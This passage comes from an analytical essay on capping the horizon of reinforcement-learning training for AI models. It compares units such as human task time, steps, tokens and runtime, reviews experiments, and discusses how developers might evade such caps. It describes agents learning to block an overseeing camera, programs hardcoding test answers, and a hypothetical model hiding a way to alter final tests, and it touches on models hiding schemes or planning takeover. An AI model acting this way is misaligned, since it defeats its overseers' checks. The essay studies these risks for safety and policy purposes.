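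The third experiment varied the horizon, which is the number of steps over which the agent optimised its reward, from 1 to 50. Episodes lasted up to 50 steps. In a small grid world with two boxes, the agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could earn more by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera.

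The grid experiment is the clearest evidence that human task time can fail to track the incentive to plan ahead. The puzzle, and therefore the time a person would need to solve it, stayed the same, but changing the horizon was enough to make an honest agent tamper with the camera. However, the grid world is very simple, and the language model experiments had only two steps. None of the three experiments tested MONA on a task that would take a person days.

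MONA's effect depends on where the approval comes from. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval for that summary. The hidden references to nationality came back, even though training still optimised one step at a time. An inspector therefore could not conclude from a record of immediate rewards that training gave the model no incentive to plan for later outcomes.

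MONA also cannot prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the listed answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step too short for an agent to do anything unacceptably dangerous. They also expect some loss of ability, because MONA does not teach good strategies that an overseer fails to recognise. Their example is Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They do not recommend training with MONA for now, because current systems can do only limited harm.

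Carlsmith describes a similar approach on a much larger scale. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, and asks an AI for a plan and then for the next steps as events unfold. The AI cares only about the reward for its latest suggestion. If the person can recognise good suggestions, even without being able to think of them, the AI may help with a year-long project without having a year-long goal of its own. Carlsmith admits that some tasks may be too hard for people to check, and that developers may find it more effective to train on the long-term result. A cap on human task time would treat training on each suggestion and training on the long-term result alike, because the project would take a human the same time in both cases.

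### The five tasks again

Of the five invented tasks in the previous section, the long proof and the simulated shop pose the biggest problems for using human time to measure the incentive to plan ahead. Each episode is assumed to use ordinary RL with a final score and no discount.

The proof in task B would take a person 40 hours, but the model writes it in one reply. Training can reward planning within the text, since an early lemma may make the conclusion possible. But the model receives no response from its surroundings before the proof is scored, so it cannot change them and then exploit the change later in the episode. MONA would not shorten the horizon, since the episode has only one step. The eight-hour cap forbids this task, even though training on it would give little reward for the kind of planning that worries supporters of a cap.

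Task E, the shop, would take a person only five hours, so the human-time cap allows it. The task rewards the model on the last day of a simulated year for what it did on the first, so the model can learn to accept losses in spring to put a competitor out of business by autumn. If the developer set γ to 0.99 per simulated day, the final profit would have a weight of only about 0.03 in the reward for the first day's action. If the developer used MONA, the final profit would have no weight. Neither change would affect the human time, which would still be five hours.

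Human task time tracks the incentive to plan ahead better on task D, the 1,000 unrelated questions. A final score for the whole set would give the first answer some credit for later answers, even though it cannot influence them. Over many attempts, the lucky and unlucky results on later questions cancel out, so training does not consistently favour a first answer that prepares for the rest. METR's rule counts the set as a series of one-minute tasks, which fits this weak incentive.

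The linked repairs in task A do reward planning, because a careless early change can cause a fault a hundred steps later. A person needs six hours for them, so an eight-hour cap allows them but a four-hour cap would not. In task C, the model waits three days for the result of a training run but takes only ten steps. A per-step discount would hardly affect this task, because with γ at 0.99 the final reward still has a weight of 0.91 for the first action.

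### The best case for human time

These five tasks are deliberately hard cases for human time, which may work better on ordinary tasks. A person who spends 40 hours on a connected project usually has to divide it into subgoals, remember what has failed and go back to correct mistakes. An outcome reward for such a project reinforces early actions that make the later work easier. A ten-minute task offers fewer chances for such actions. If developers keep γ at 1 and score only the result, a set of 40-hour tasks will probably reward more planning than a set of ten-minute tasks, even if some tasks are exceptions.

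METR's definition of a task strengthens this case because it excludes long lists of separate jobs. If models struggle mainly with stringing steps together, as METR suggests, training on tasks that take humans longer would mostly improve their ability to do this.

The closest experimental support comes from *ProCredit* (2026), which gives a model credit for progress at each turn. With γ at 0.95, a turn's credit for a later reward shrinks by 5% with each turn of delay, leaving about 36% after 20 turns. Models trained with this discount used fewer turns than models trained without one. Their accuracy fell, mainly on medium and hard tasks, because those tasks needed more turns.

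This result fits the idea that hard tasks depend more on rewards that reach back to much earlier steps. But *ProCredit* sorts tasks by difficulty rather than by human time. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis suggests that difficulty does not always rise much with human time, since a 25-minute task in METR's data is barely harder for a model than a three-minute one. More turns do not always mean more planning either. A model may need 30 turns because it is carrying out a careful plan, or because it tries one repair after another until something works.

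Human time also includes work that involves no planning, such as reading unfamiliar code or watching a long film. It therefore plausibly tracks the incentive to plan ahead on average across connected tasks, but the evidence for this is indirect. The case for a legal rule that judges each task separately is much weaker.

### Which unit comes closest?

When training uses an undiscounted outcome reward, environment steps are probably the unit that best tracks the incentive to plan ahead. At each step the model sees the effects of earlier actions and can act on them, so more steps give it more opportunities to prepare for something and benefit later. Many RL methods for agents also apply discounts per step, and MONA measures its horizon in steps. On the five tasks, a cap of 100 steps forbids the linked repairs and the shop and allows the proof. It clearly gives the wrong result for the unrelated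 questions, and arguably for the training run with the three-day wait.

Human task time would be a better unit than steps where developers can combine many commands into one step. Runtime fits Shah's argument best when an agent acts in the real world. A token count reflects planning within a long reply, which a step count misses, but it also rises when the model only reads more.

None of the units measures how training assigns credit. A better measure would be the number of steps between an action and the last reward that noticeably affects how training updates on that action. With one-step MONA, this number is 1. With γ at 0.99, it is about 460 if rewards discounted to less than 1% of their value are ignored. With no discount, it is the number of steps left in the episode. An inspector would have to get it from the developer's training code and settings, because the task alone does not determine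 it.

Even this number would not account for what the overseer foresees. If an expert scores a single reply by forecasting profits ten years from now, the number is still 1. Whether that training is safer than a ten-year episode depends on whether the expert would notice a plan that earns the profits by taking control away from people.

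## Does training on short tasks keep a model's planning short?

A horizon cap would limit the length of the tasks a model trains on, but people could still give the finished model work of any length. The model might be able to do much longer tasks than it trained on, and it might pursue effects much further ahead than its training rewarded. Researchers have run several experiments on the first possibility but very few that bear on the second.

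### Sudoku with more empty squares

Long tasks are usually also hard, so it is difficult to tell whether length or difficulty makes a model fail. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, accepted at the machine learning conference ICML. They built tasks with the same decision rules and the same kind of reasoning that differ only in how many actions a solution takes. For example, a Sudoku puzzle with more empty squares takes more moves. The other tasks were web navigation and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle about getting a car out of a traffic jam. According to labindex, a website that catalogues AI papers, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters.

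RL became severely unstable on the longer versions, although only the length had changed. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how rarely attempts succeeded and how hard it was to tell which actions earned the score.

Training became stable again when the researchers either let the model combine several actions into one, such as filling three squares in a single move, or divided the puzzle into subgoals. Models trained this way also did better on versions longer than any in their training. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), an automated summary of the study, gives the example of a model that trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty squares and could solve puzzles with 45. The improvement did not carry over to puzzles that needed a new solving technique. The researchers call the improvement on longer versions horizon generalisation, a term that *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*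 (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) had used for agents that train on nearby goals and then reach distant ones.

Part of this effect arises because small chances of a mistake compound over a long sequence. If one mistake ruins the puzzle, a model that gets 95% of moves right solves 28% of puzzles with 25 moves and 10% of those with 45. At 99%, the figures are 78% and 64%. Training on short puzzles therefore also prepares the model for long ones if it makes each move more reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* makes the general point that small gains in accuracy per step can produce very large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

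The study is weaker evidence about a cap in human time than it looks, because some of its training was shorter only in the number of steps the model took. Bundling moves reduces that number, but a person needs just as long to fill in the puzzle.

### Chains of school problems

Other researchers lengthen tasks by linking existing problems, which makes it easier to see how far training carries over to longer tasks. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) links school maths problems into chains and rewards the model only for the final answer. In one chain, the first problem asks how much a babysitter earned, and the answer is $10. The second asks how much more money someone needs to buy a wallet that costs ten times that amount, and the answer is $5. In the third, someone writes a letter with that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, and the final answer is 1,040 pages a year.

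The table shows how often Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, solved chains of different lengths after different kinds of RL. In the last three rows, training began with single problems and moved to longer chains in stages.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Single problems only, equal computing power | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
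| Chains of up to 2 | 85.9% | 56.2% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| Chains of up to 3 | 84.9% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 15.6% | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| Chains of up to 5 | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% | 3.5% |

Training on single problems hardly helped with chains of problems, but training on chains of up to three problems more than doubled success on chains of four, which the model had never seen. So whether training on short tasks helps with long ones depends on whether the short tasks already contain some of what makes long tasks hard.

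Motwani and colleagues argue that this missing element is more than accuracy per step. If the untrained model's errors were independent, it would solve 0.828², or 69%, of two-problem chains, and it solved only 35%. They describe the chance *s*ⱼ of still being right after problem *j* as

*s*ⱼ = *p* · σⱼ · *s*ⱼ₋₁

Here *p* is the accuracy on single problems, and σⱼ represents any extra skill needed at position *j*, such as keeping track of earlier results. The table implies that σ₂ was about 0.51 before training, 0.49 after training on single problems and 0.76 after training on pairs.

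The gains extended to other kinds of reasoning. After training on chains of up to five, the model's accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5% on AIME 2024, a much harder maths contest, and from 22.9% to 47.1% on logic puzzles. It fell slightly on geometry.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R-Horizon*, found a similar pattern with a larger model and harder problems. They linked problems into chains by replacing one number in each problem with the previous problem's answer plus a constant. Even strong models did badly on these chains. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from the AIME 2025 contest but only 24.6% of chains of five.

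They then trained R1-Qwen-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on single problems, pairs or chains of four. They tested it on chains of eight problems from MATH500, a standard collection. Before training, it solved 11.8% of these chains. Training on single problems lowered this to 8.4%, training on pairs raised it to 21.4%, and training on chains of four raised it to 50.6%. Accuracy on single MATH500 problems stayed between 93% and 96% throughout, so nearly all of the improvement came from handling chains better.

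These chains have no obvious length in human time. If each problem takes a person ten minutes, a chain of eight suggests one 80-minute task, because the problems have to be done in order. But eight people could do one problem each and pass on a single number, so under METR's rule about splitting work, an inspector might count eight ten-minute tasks.

### Where longer tasks still defeat the model

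Models trained on short problems do not reliably generalise to longer ones. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong and colleagues (2026) had models find the shortest route between two points on a map. The models did well on maps they had never seen but consistently failed when the route was longer than those in training. RL made training more stable but did not extend this limit, and extra computation when answering did not remove it.

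A second negative result comes from supervised training, in which a model copies worked examples instead of learning from a score. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B learned to complete four-action workflows perfectly, but then completed 25% of eight-action workflows and none with sixteen actions. Accumulated mistakes do not fully explain this. When the researchers supplied the correct earlier actions, the model still correctly chose only 69% of the actions after the fourth in the eight-action workflows, and 50% in the sixteen-action ones.

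The length at which agents start to fail also varies with the kind of work. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on GPT-5 and Claude models in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, using more than 3,100 attempts at tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and robots. They measured length as the smallest number of actions needed to complete a task, so an agent's detours didn't count. Buying headphones for under $200 on a website, for example, takes eight actions. A robot agent that reliably makes a single movement may fail completely when it must make three in a row, while web agents can remain reliable at that length. The researchers did not vary the agents' training, but their result makes it unlikely that one multiplier could convert the length of training tasks into the length of work a model can do.

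### Ability is not the same as aims

All of these experiments measure whether a model can finish a longer task that someone has given it. The model that solves a Sudoku with 45 empty squares works towards a full grid, as it did with 25. The test would not show whether the model also had aims beyond the puzzle. Supporters of a cap worry about such aims because an agent without them has little reason to prepare to escape control, however long its task is.

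The closest evidence concerns agents' habits, such as when they stop working. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained on examples of different lengths, from 4K to 16K. Agents trained on the shortest examples gave up too early, and those trained on the longest kept going too long. On one easy task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13 rounds on average, while the 16K agent succeeded in three of eight and took 23. On another, the 16K agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting flaw and broke the script while trying to fix it.

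Longer training had therefore changed what the agent tended to do as well as what it could do. But an agent can persist with a task it was given without having aims of its own or plans beyond that task.

None of these studies measured whether longer RL tasks give a model longer-term aims, and no well-known experiment has. In the MONA grid world, agents that optimised over more steps learned to block the camera, but they benefited from this within the same episode.

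Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on tasks of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, with the same rules and no discount. They would then offer each copy a choice between a small gain now and a larger one after 5,000 steps, without telling it which to prefer. If the copies trained on longer tasks chose the later gain more often, task length would have affected their aims. The researchers would first have to check that every copy could predict the later gain, because otherwise they might again be measuring ability. They would also need to make the choice look like ordinary work, since a capable model might otherwise recognise it as a test.

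### How quickly could a model acquire long-run goals?

Without such an experiment, people in the debate have to rely on arguments. In the thread under Barak and Edelman's essay, a participant who seems to be Barak suggested that the way developers train models almost directly contradicts long-term goals. By a rough estimate, training takes one update per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs 100 billion updates, each based on a score. If each update needed an hour-long episode, even a million copies working in parallel would take more than 11 years. Developers therefore need scores they can get from short, limited exchanges.

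Another commenter agreed that this makes it harder to learn complex skills that nobody can score until much later, but did not think it stops a model from pursuing long-run goals. A language model trained only to predict the next token still learns a good deal about how events unfold over years, and can make reasonable judgements about what an action would lead to. Developers could therefore quickly fine-tune a capable model to use that knowledge for long-run goals, or the model might come to do so without anyone intending it. The commenter described most planning as short-horizon thinking applied to long-horizon questions, as when a person writes a ten-year plan in an afternoon.

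Elsewhere in the thread, Barak appears to reply that training on longer horizons costs more, because the training signal gets weaker and suitable data scarcer, while the benefit may shrink. The most economical horizon could therefore stay short for a long time, far below what an AI would need to plan a takeover.

The cost argument has weakened since 2022. Researchers now use RL on episodes far longer than a chatbot reply, although even a million tokens of work on a desktop computer falls far short of planning a takeover. Motwani and colleagues started RL from a model with 3 billion parameters that had already learned a lot, so they used only 200 updates at each chain length.

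Their staged method also reduces the amount of training that long tasks require. Suppose a model gets each of 20 linked steps right 80% of the time. It completes the whole chain in only about 1% of attempts and learns little from the rest. If it first learns to get each of the first 19 steps right 99% of the time, it reaches the last step in 83% of attempts. In a simplified model, Motwani and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with task length when training starts on the full task, but only linearly when training proceeds in stages. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* reaches a compatible conclusion: methods like this save so much that forecasters can't estimate training cost well simply by assuming that it rises with horizon length.

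A cap would make competence at very long tasks more expensive by cutting off the later stages, but it might have much less effect on a model's goals. The cost argument is about how well a model can do long tasks, while the commenter was worried about what the model tries to achieve, so both could be right. A model might pursue a distant goal clumsily. Whether that is dangerous depends partly on how much of its skill has carried over from short tasks.

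One participant in the thread was more hopeful, and expected that a model trained mostly on small, human-like steps, then fine-tuned lightly on whether it reaches the goal, would take much the same steps more competently. But the participant warned against penalising steps that people dislike while still rewarding success, because this would probably teach the model to hide its scheme.

### Learners that should care only about the present

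Even if every episode is short and rewards nothing beyond its end, other parts of the training process can favour later effects. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this with a very simple learner.

The learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. At each time step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the one before it.

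| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the reward at the current step and subtracts 1 from the reward at the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so that training counted only the present reward and each time step was in effect a separate episode. A learner trained this way should defect, and with an ordinary RL method it almost always did.

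The result changed when they added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many learners now cooperated, giving up present reward to benefit the next step. The reward for each step was the same as before, but a learner that had just cooperated started its next step in a better position, so it scored higher at selection and was more likely to be copied. Cooperation was more common in larger populations and when selection happened more often.

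Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without selection, using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. With γ at 0 and no population, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous move, so most of the rewards it recorded for cooperating came when it had also cooperated on the previous step. This made cooperation look better than it was at any single step.

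These learners were far too simple to have aims. The policy in the population experiment was a single number that set the probability of defecting. Still, the experiment shows that training can produce behaviour that gives up reward now for more reward later, even when the stated reward counts only the present.

Something similar could happen under a horizon cap. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a sales agent in ten-minute episodes, lets them deal with real customers, and each month keeps whichever version has earned the most. Every episode complies with a one-hour cap, but the monthly choice favours an agent that makes customers dependent on it. This can only happen if the effects of one episode last into later ones, which they would not in the leap-year repair, where each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the program.

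Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy based on the same idea. They moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner received the benefit of its cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly its original level, though it still occurred up to 20% of the time with small populations and frequent selection. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made a recommendation system more accurate and had also made users' interests change faster and further.

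### What a limit of eight hours would mean

If a law limits RL to tasks that take people up to eight hours, the trained model may handle 16-hour tasks, or it may fail well before that. In the experiments above, models attempted tasks twice as long as the longest in their training. R1-Qwen-7B solved about half of them, the workflow model a quarter, and the model trained on chains of up to three school problems about 3%. All of these tasks take people far less than eight hours, so success rates on 16-hour tasks may fall outside this range.

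Choosing another unit would not solve this problem. A model trained in episodes of 100 steps can take more than 100 in use, because the harness lets it continue. The same is true of tokens and runtime. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the length a task requires from the actual length of an agent's run, and notes that repeated failures can stretch a 20-operation task to 80 operations.

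Long runs also don't necessarily matter most. In an example from the same paper, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but changed the outside world only twice, by renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. A model trained only on ten-minute tasks could do either in a single step.

A regulator who wants to limit how long a model can work would have to test the finished model, for instance by measuring its time horizon as METR does. That measurement would still not show how far ahead the model aims.

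## How could a developer get round a cap in each unit?

A developer can comply with a horizon cap by training on shorter work, as the law intends. It can also leave the training almost unchanged and reduce only the number measured against the cap. Limits on training compute have the same weakness. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several ways to make a model more capable while staying under such a limit. For example, a developer can use an existing model to teach a new one, which may cut the compute counted toward the limit by up to a factor of ten. The paper recommends that regulators allow for this saving when they calculate the total.

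To compare the four units, suppose a model has to build a booking system for a hotel chain in ten connected stages, a job that would take a skilled person 40 hours. The runtime cap is two hours because models usually work faster than people.

| Unit | Cap | Whole project | Each of ten parts | Reduction needed without splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human task time | 8 hours | 40 hours | 4 hours | 5 times |
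| Environment steps | 100 | 360 | 36 | 3.6 times |
| Tokens | 250,000 | 600,000 | 60,000 | 2.4 times |
| Wall-clock runtime | 2 hours | 8 hours | 48 minutes | 4 times |

The whole project breaks all four caps. If the developer cuts it into ten parts, each part complies with all four.

### Ten legal parts of a 40-hour project

In the split version, the model starts each part with the files and notes left by the previous part. Under METR's rule, the project would still count as one 40-hour task because the stages depend on each other. But the developer's records would list ten four-hour tasks.

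Whether the split defeats the purpose of the cap depends on how the developer scores the parts. The developer might score each part only on its own tests, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Or it might also add a point to every part's score if the finished system passes its final tests. The next table, again with invented figures, gives the average score for three things the model could do in part 1.

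| What the model does in part 1 | Part 1 passes | Finished system passes | Average score, own tests only | Average score with final result added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a quick design | 90% | 30% | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Uses a careful design that suits later stages | 80% | 60% | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Uses a quick design and hides a way to alter the final tests | 85% | 95% | 0.85 | 1.80 |

If each part is scored only on its own tests, training favours the quick design. Results in part 10 don't affect the score for part 1, so no action is rewarded for results that come more than four hours of human work later. The developer therefore complies with both the wording and the purpose of the cap. But the system works only 30% of the time, unless the developer writes tests for part 1 that check whether the design will suit the later stages.

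Adding the final result to the reward restores the incentive to plan over the whole project. Training now favours the hidden access, which the model sets up in part 1 and uses in part 10. The reward can reinforce actions taken up to 40 hours of human work earlier, five times the legal limit, although each of the ten parts is still labelled "4 hours".

Even a small share of the final result can be enough. If the developer multiplies it by a weight *w* before adding it, the hidden access beats the quick design when

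0.85 + 0.95*w* > 0.90 + 0.30*w*

which is true for any *w* above about 0.08. The careful design needs a weight above 0.33 to beat the quick one. With a weight of 0.2, training would therefore reward tampering without rewarding better planning of the system.

Researchers already train models on split runs, for a reason unrelated to caps. A long run may exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with a limit of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens. When space runs low, the model writes a summary, and a new segment starts from the summary and the last two exchanges. Training handles the segments separately but gives each one the score of the finished task. With up to three summaries, a run can be about four times as long as the limit. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used the method in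 its training.

Li and colleagues took care to preserve the timing of the reward. If training places the final score at the end of every segment, early actions get too much credit because the result seems closer to them than it was. They therefore reduced each segment's credit according to how many tokens the model wrote after it, much as training on an unsplit run would.

Other methods also reward segments based on the whole run. *ReSum* (2025) gives every segment the same score, based on the final answer. *FoldAct* (2025) adds 0.2 to the reward for a summary if the model used it and the whole task later succeeded. *ECHO* (2026) shares a run's score among its segments and states that "the segment index is only bookkeeping". Under a cap, a developer could call each segment an episode without changing anything else.

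In *Traverse*, Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026) found that giving the final score to every segment made training web-search agents unstable, partly because an agent may succeed only after discarding misleading evidence from earlier segments. They instead trained only on the last segment, so the final score gives no direct credit to actions in earlier ones. Both methods produce logs of segments joined by summaries, but *CompactionRL* applies the final reward to actions much further back.

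A law could close this gap by adding up the human time of all parts whose scores depend on the same result. An inspector could find the shared score in the training code, but not from the tasks and their labels alone. The developer also has to keep its record of part 1 until part 10 ends, which leaves evidence that the parts are linked.

A developer could avoid even that wait with a critic, a second network that predicts the final score from the work so far. Li and colleagues use one to decide how much credit to give each token. If a developer ended the episode after part 1 and used the critic's prediction as the score, an accurate critic would restore the same incentive before part 2 began. The inspector would have to check what the critic had learned to predict.

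Splitting a project resembles structuring, in which bank customers split a large sum to avoid official attention. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) applies the term to developers who divide a training run among several cloud companies, and proposes that those companies share information. The parts of such a run have to exchange updates to the model, though not always often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) mentions one run over the internet that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The parts of a split project, however, need to share only files, notes and the final score. Cloud companies would have little chance of noticing, because these would look like ordinary data.

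### Faster people, better tools and more context

A developer could also keep the 40-hour project whole and bring its recorded human time below eight hours. It might hire people who work 1.5 times as fast as typical professionals. A briefing from the engineers who wrote the existing software might halve the remaining time. The developer might also give the workers a newer AI assistant. In METR's pilot study, people with a newer assistant worked 1.8 times as fast as people with an older one. Together, these changes would make the work 1.5 × 2 × 1.8 = 5.4 times as fast, reducing 40 hours to 7.4.

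Only the 1.8 was measured, on a single task, and the three effects might overlap. But each choice has an innocent explanation, since any employer would prefer fast, well-equipped people who know the project. A law could specify the baseliners' experience, tools and briefing. A regulator could then detect violations by having other people repeat some of the tasks under those conditions.

A developer could also get a low figure by timing many people and reporting only the fastest. Given the spread METR found between baseliners, the fastest four of twelve people would on average take about 45% of the typical time, so a 16-hour task would appear to take about 7.2 hours. Twelve 16-hour attempts at $100 an hour cost $19,200 per task, or $1.9 billion for 100,000 tasks, so a developer could afford this only for templates that each produce many tasks. The law could require developers to register every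 attempt before it starts, and baseliners would know if their own attempts had disappeared from the record.

### Descriptions and averages

If experts estimate the time from a written description, the developer can evade the cap by giving them an easier version of the task than the model gets. For example, the model might be told only that "some bookings show the wrong date" and have to search the whole program for the cause, while the experts read "correct the leap-year rule in the date function" and estimate ten minutes. If the model also gets the experts' version, its task is short and the developer hasn't evaded the cap.

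Honest edits to a task can also change its human time. When METR updated its tasks in early 2026, it revised the definitions of 40 to correct problems such as confusing descriptions and scoring errors, and gave 13 of those a new human time. A developer could make similar edits to get lower times, or ask a language model to estimate the human time for twenty wordings of a task and then submit the wording with the lowest estimate.

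The pass mark leaves more room for evasion. Suppose a task is to make a program run faster, and the training score keeps rising as the program gets faster. A person might need two hours to make it 10% faster and 20 hours to make it ten times faster. The developer could define success as a 10% gain and label the task "2 hours", while training still rewarded the model for the larger gain. To prevent this, the law could require the label to give the time a person would need to match the model's highest score. An inspector could detect a mismatch by comparing the label with the scoring program and the training scores.

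The choice of average matters less and is easier to control. If five people finish a task in 5, 6, 7, 12 and 20 hours, the median is 7 hours, the geometric mean 8.7 and the arithmetic mean 10. Only the median is under an eight-hour cap. A developer that could choose separately for each task would always take the lowest figure, and would leave out failed attempts whenever that lowered it further. The law can prevent this by specifying one formula and one rule for failed attempts, and anyone with the individual times could check the result.

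### Pressure on METR's chart

No developer has yet had to meet a legal limit in human task time, but AI companies already care how their models do on METR's chart. The essay *How to game the METR plot* argues that the chart is easy to influence, sometimes by accident. In 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original collection contained only 14 tasks of that length, so one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Most of the 14 concern cybersecurity contests or machine learning, and METR publicly documents what the tasks involve, so a company could buy similar tasks and train on them.

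The essay's example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours but on none that take two to four hours. Only six tasks were in the longer range, and most were cybersecurity contests. The essay suggests that the model failed them because Anthropic was cautious about training it in cybersecurity. If so, METR's estimate of a 59-minute horizon partly reflected Anthropic's choice of training material.

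The essay doesn't accuse companies of training for the chart. OpenAI, for example, openly aimed to improve its coding models at these kinds of work, probably for reasons other than the chart. In the comments, a METR employee rejected a separate claim that the exponential trend came from the type of curve METR fits. But one of the original paper's authors agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the chart's main limitations. Cotra noted that by March 2026 the longest tasks were the ones in short supply.

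This history is only partly relevant to a cap. Training on METR's kinds of task raises a model's success rate but does not change the human times. Under a cap, the developer would want lower human times and would not care about the success rate. It could also influence those times, which it cannot do with METR's chart. A training set may contain many thousands of tasks, so a lucky result on two of them would hardly matter.

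A small public test is a danger here too. A regulator might check a developer's time estimates against a few dozen tasks that people have already timed. If the developer knew those tasks, it could tune its estimator to be accurate on them and too low on everything else. To prevent this, the regulator could keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly. It could also detect such tuning by checking whether the estimator did worse on new tasks than on old ones.

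### Terser text, larger steps and faster chips

The other three units depend on how the model does the work, so a developer can lower the measured horizon by changing its methods. Many of these changes also save money, which makes it hard to prove that the developer intended to evade the law.

To get the booking system under the token cap, the model has to use 350,000 fewer tokens. Agents that plan first and revise only when necessary have matched other agents' results with a third to a half as many tokens, which would bring the booking system's total to between 200,000 and 300,000. Training can reduce token use further, and Ma and colleagues already penalise long runs and heavy token use. Under a legal cap, developers might also teach models to reason in abbreviations, which would make the reasoning harder for people to check.

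A developer can also get round a token cap by restarting the count. In Ma and colleagues' harness, the model gets a fresh token budget after each summary, but its budget of up to 512 turns does not reset. A law that counted tokens in the same way would limit each segment, not the whole run. If the law instead counted characters across all segments, a developer could not get round the cap with summaries or a new tokeniser. The company that runs the model could detect violations in its usage records. A developer could still fit more work under the cap by making the model write more tersely, and the regulator could respond only by lowering the cap.

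A step cap is easier to get round. If the model puts four commands into each script, the project takes 90 steps instead of 360. The model no longer sees the result of each command before choosing the next, but it can write instructions such as "if this test fails, restore the old file" into the script. The final score still rewards it for everything the script does. Kim and colleagues found that combining actions also makes training more stable, so a developer could credibly give that as the reason for doing it.

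Under Osogami's proposal for deployed agents, the developer defines the actions and how to count them, and has an incentive to choose definitions that let the agent do useful work. Osogami sees a benefit in having the developer write the definitions, because the developer then has to work out everything the agent may do. A training cap would have to include every command that a script runs and every step that a helper agent takes. Whoever operates the computers that run the commands could check the count against system logs.

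A developer could get round a runtime cap by buying chips that are four times as fast, which would cut the eight-hour project to two hours. It could also divide independent work among several agents. The 4.2-fold speedup reported for FormaTheoria would cut eight hours to 1.9, though the booking system would probably gain less because its stages are connected. A law could add up all the agents' hours and convert them to the speed of a standard chip, which would make the cap a limit on computing work rather than on time. The data centre's operator knows which chips the developer used and for how long. Faster chips can't shorten a wait for a customer's reply or a delivery, so a runtime cap is harder to evade when the agent works in the real world.

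### Copying long work

A developer could avoid all four caps by having a model learn from worked examples, because the caps apply only to reinforcement learning. *KLong* (2026) does this with records of work too long for the model to take in at once. It cuts each record into overlapping pieces and repeats the task's instructions at the start of each. The model learns to imitate the recorded actions and receives no score for the outcome.

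A model trained only by imitation isn't rewarded for planning, but it may copy plans from a teacher model that learned them through rewards. A developer could train the teacher on 40-hour tasks in a country without a cap and use records of the teacher's work to train a second model at home. The law could extend the cap to any model that supplies training examples, much as Pistillo and Villalobos would count a teacher's contribution towards a compute threshold. Inspectors would need records of where the examples came from, and a foreign developer might refuse to provide them.

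### Which cap would be easiest to evade?

The following ranking is a judgement and not a research finding, since nobody has yet tried to enforce such a cap. It assumes that the law adds together parts that share a score, because otherwise splitting defeats all four units equally. It also assumes that independent people check the human times and that the other units are simple counts. The units run from easiest to hardest to evade:

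1. Runtime is the easiest, because a developer can buy faster chips and leave the task, the model and the reward unchanged.
2. Steps come next, because a single script can hold almost any number of commands, but the model has to learn to write such scripts.
3. Tokens are harder to reduce without limit, because the model still has to read its material and write out its work.
4. Human task time is the hardest, because faster chips, larger steps and terser text do not change how long a person needs.

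If developers time their own tasks and nobody repeats the measurements, a cap in human task time goes from being the hardest to get round to the easiest. A developer could record a 40-hour task as taking 7 hours, and nobody could tell from the training logs that the figure was false.

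## How could a rule based on human time be written and checked?

Independent people can check a developer's human times only if the law describes the measurement closely enough for two groups to carry it out in the same way. Its text would have to settle at least these points:

- what counts as one task, both when a developer splits a connected project and when it bundles unrelated jobs
- which people set the time, how well they know the project, and which tools they may use
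- whether the clock runs while a person waits for a result
- which average to take, and what to do with failed attempts
- how much error to tolerate before a task counts as too long
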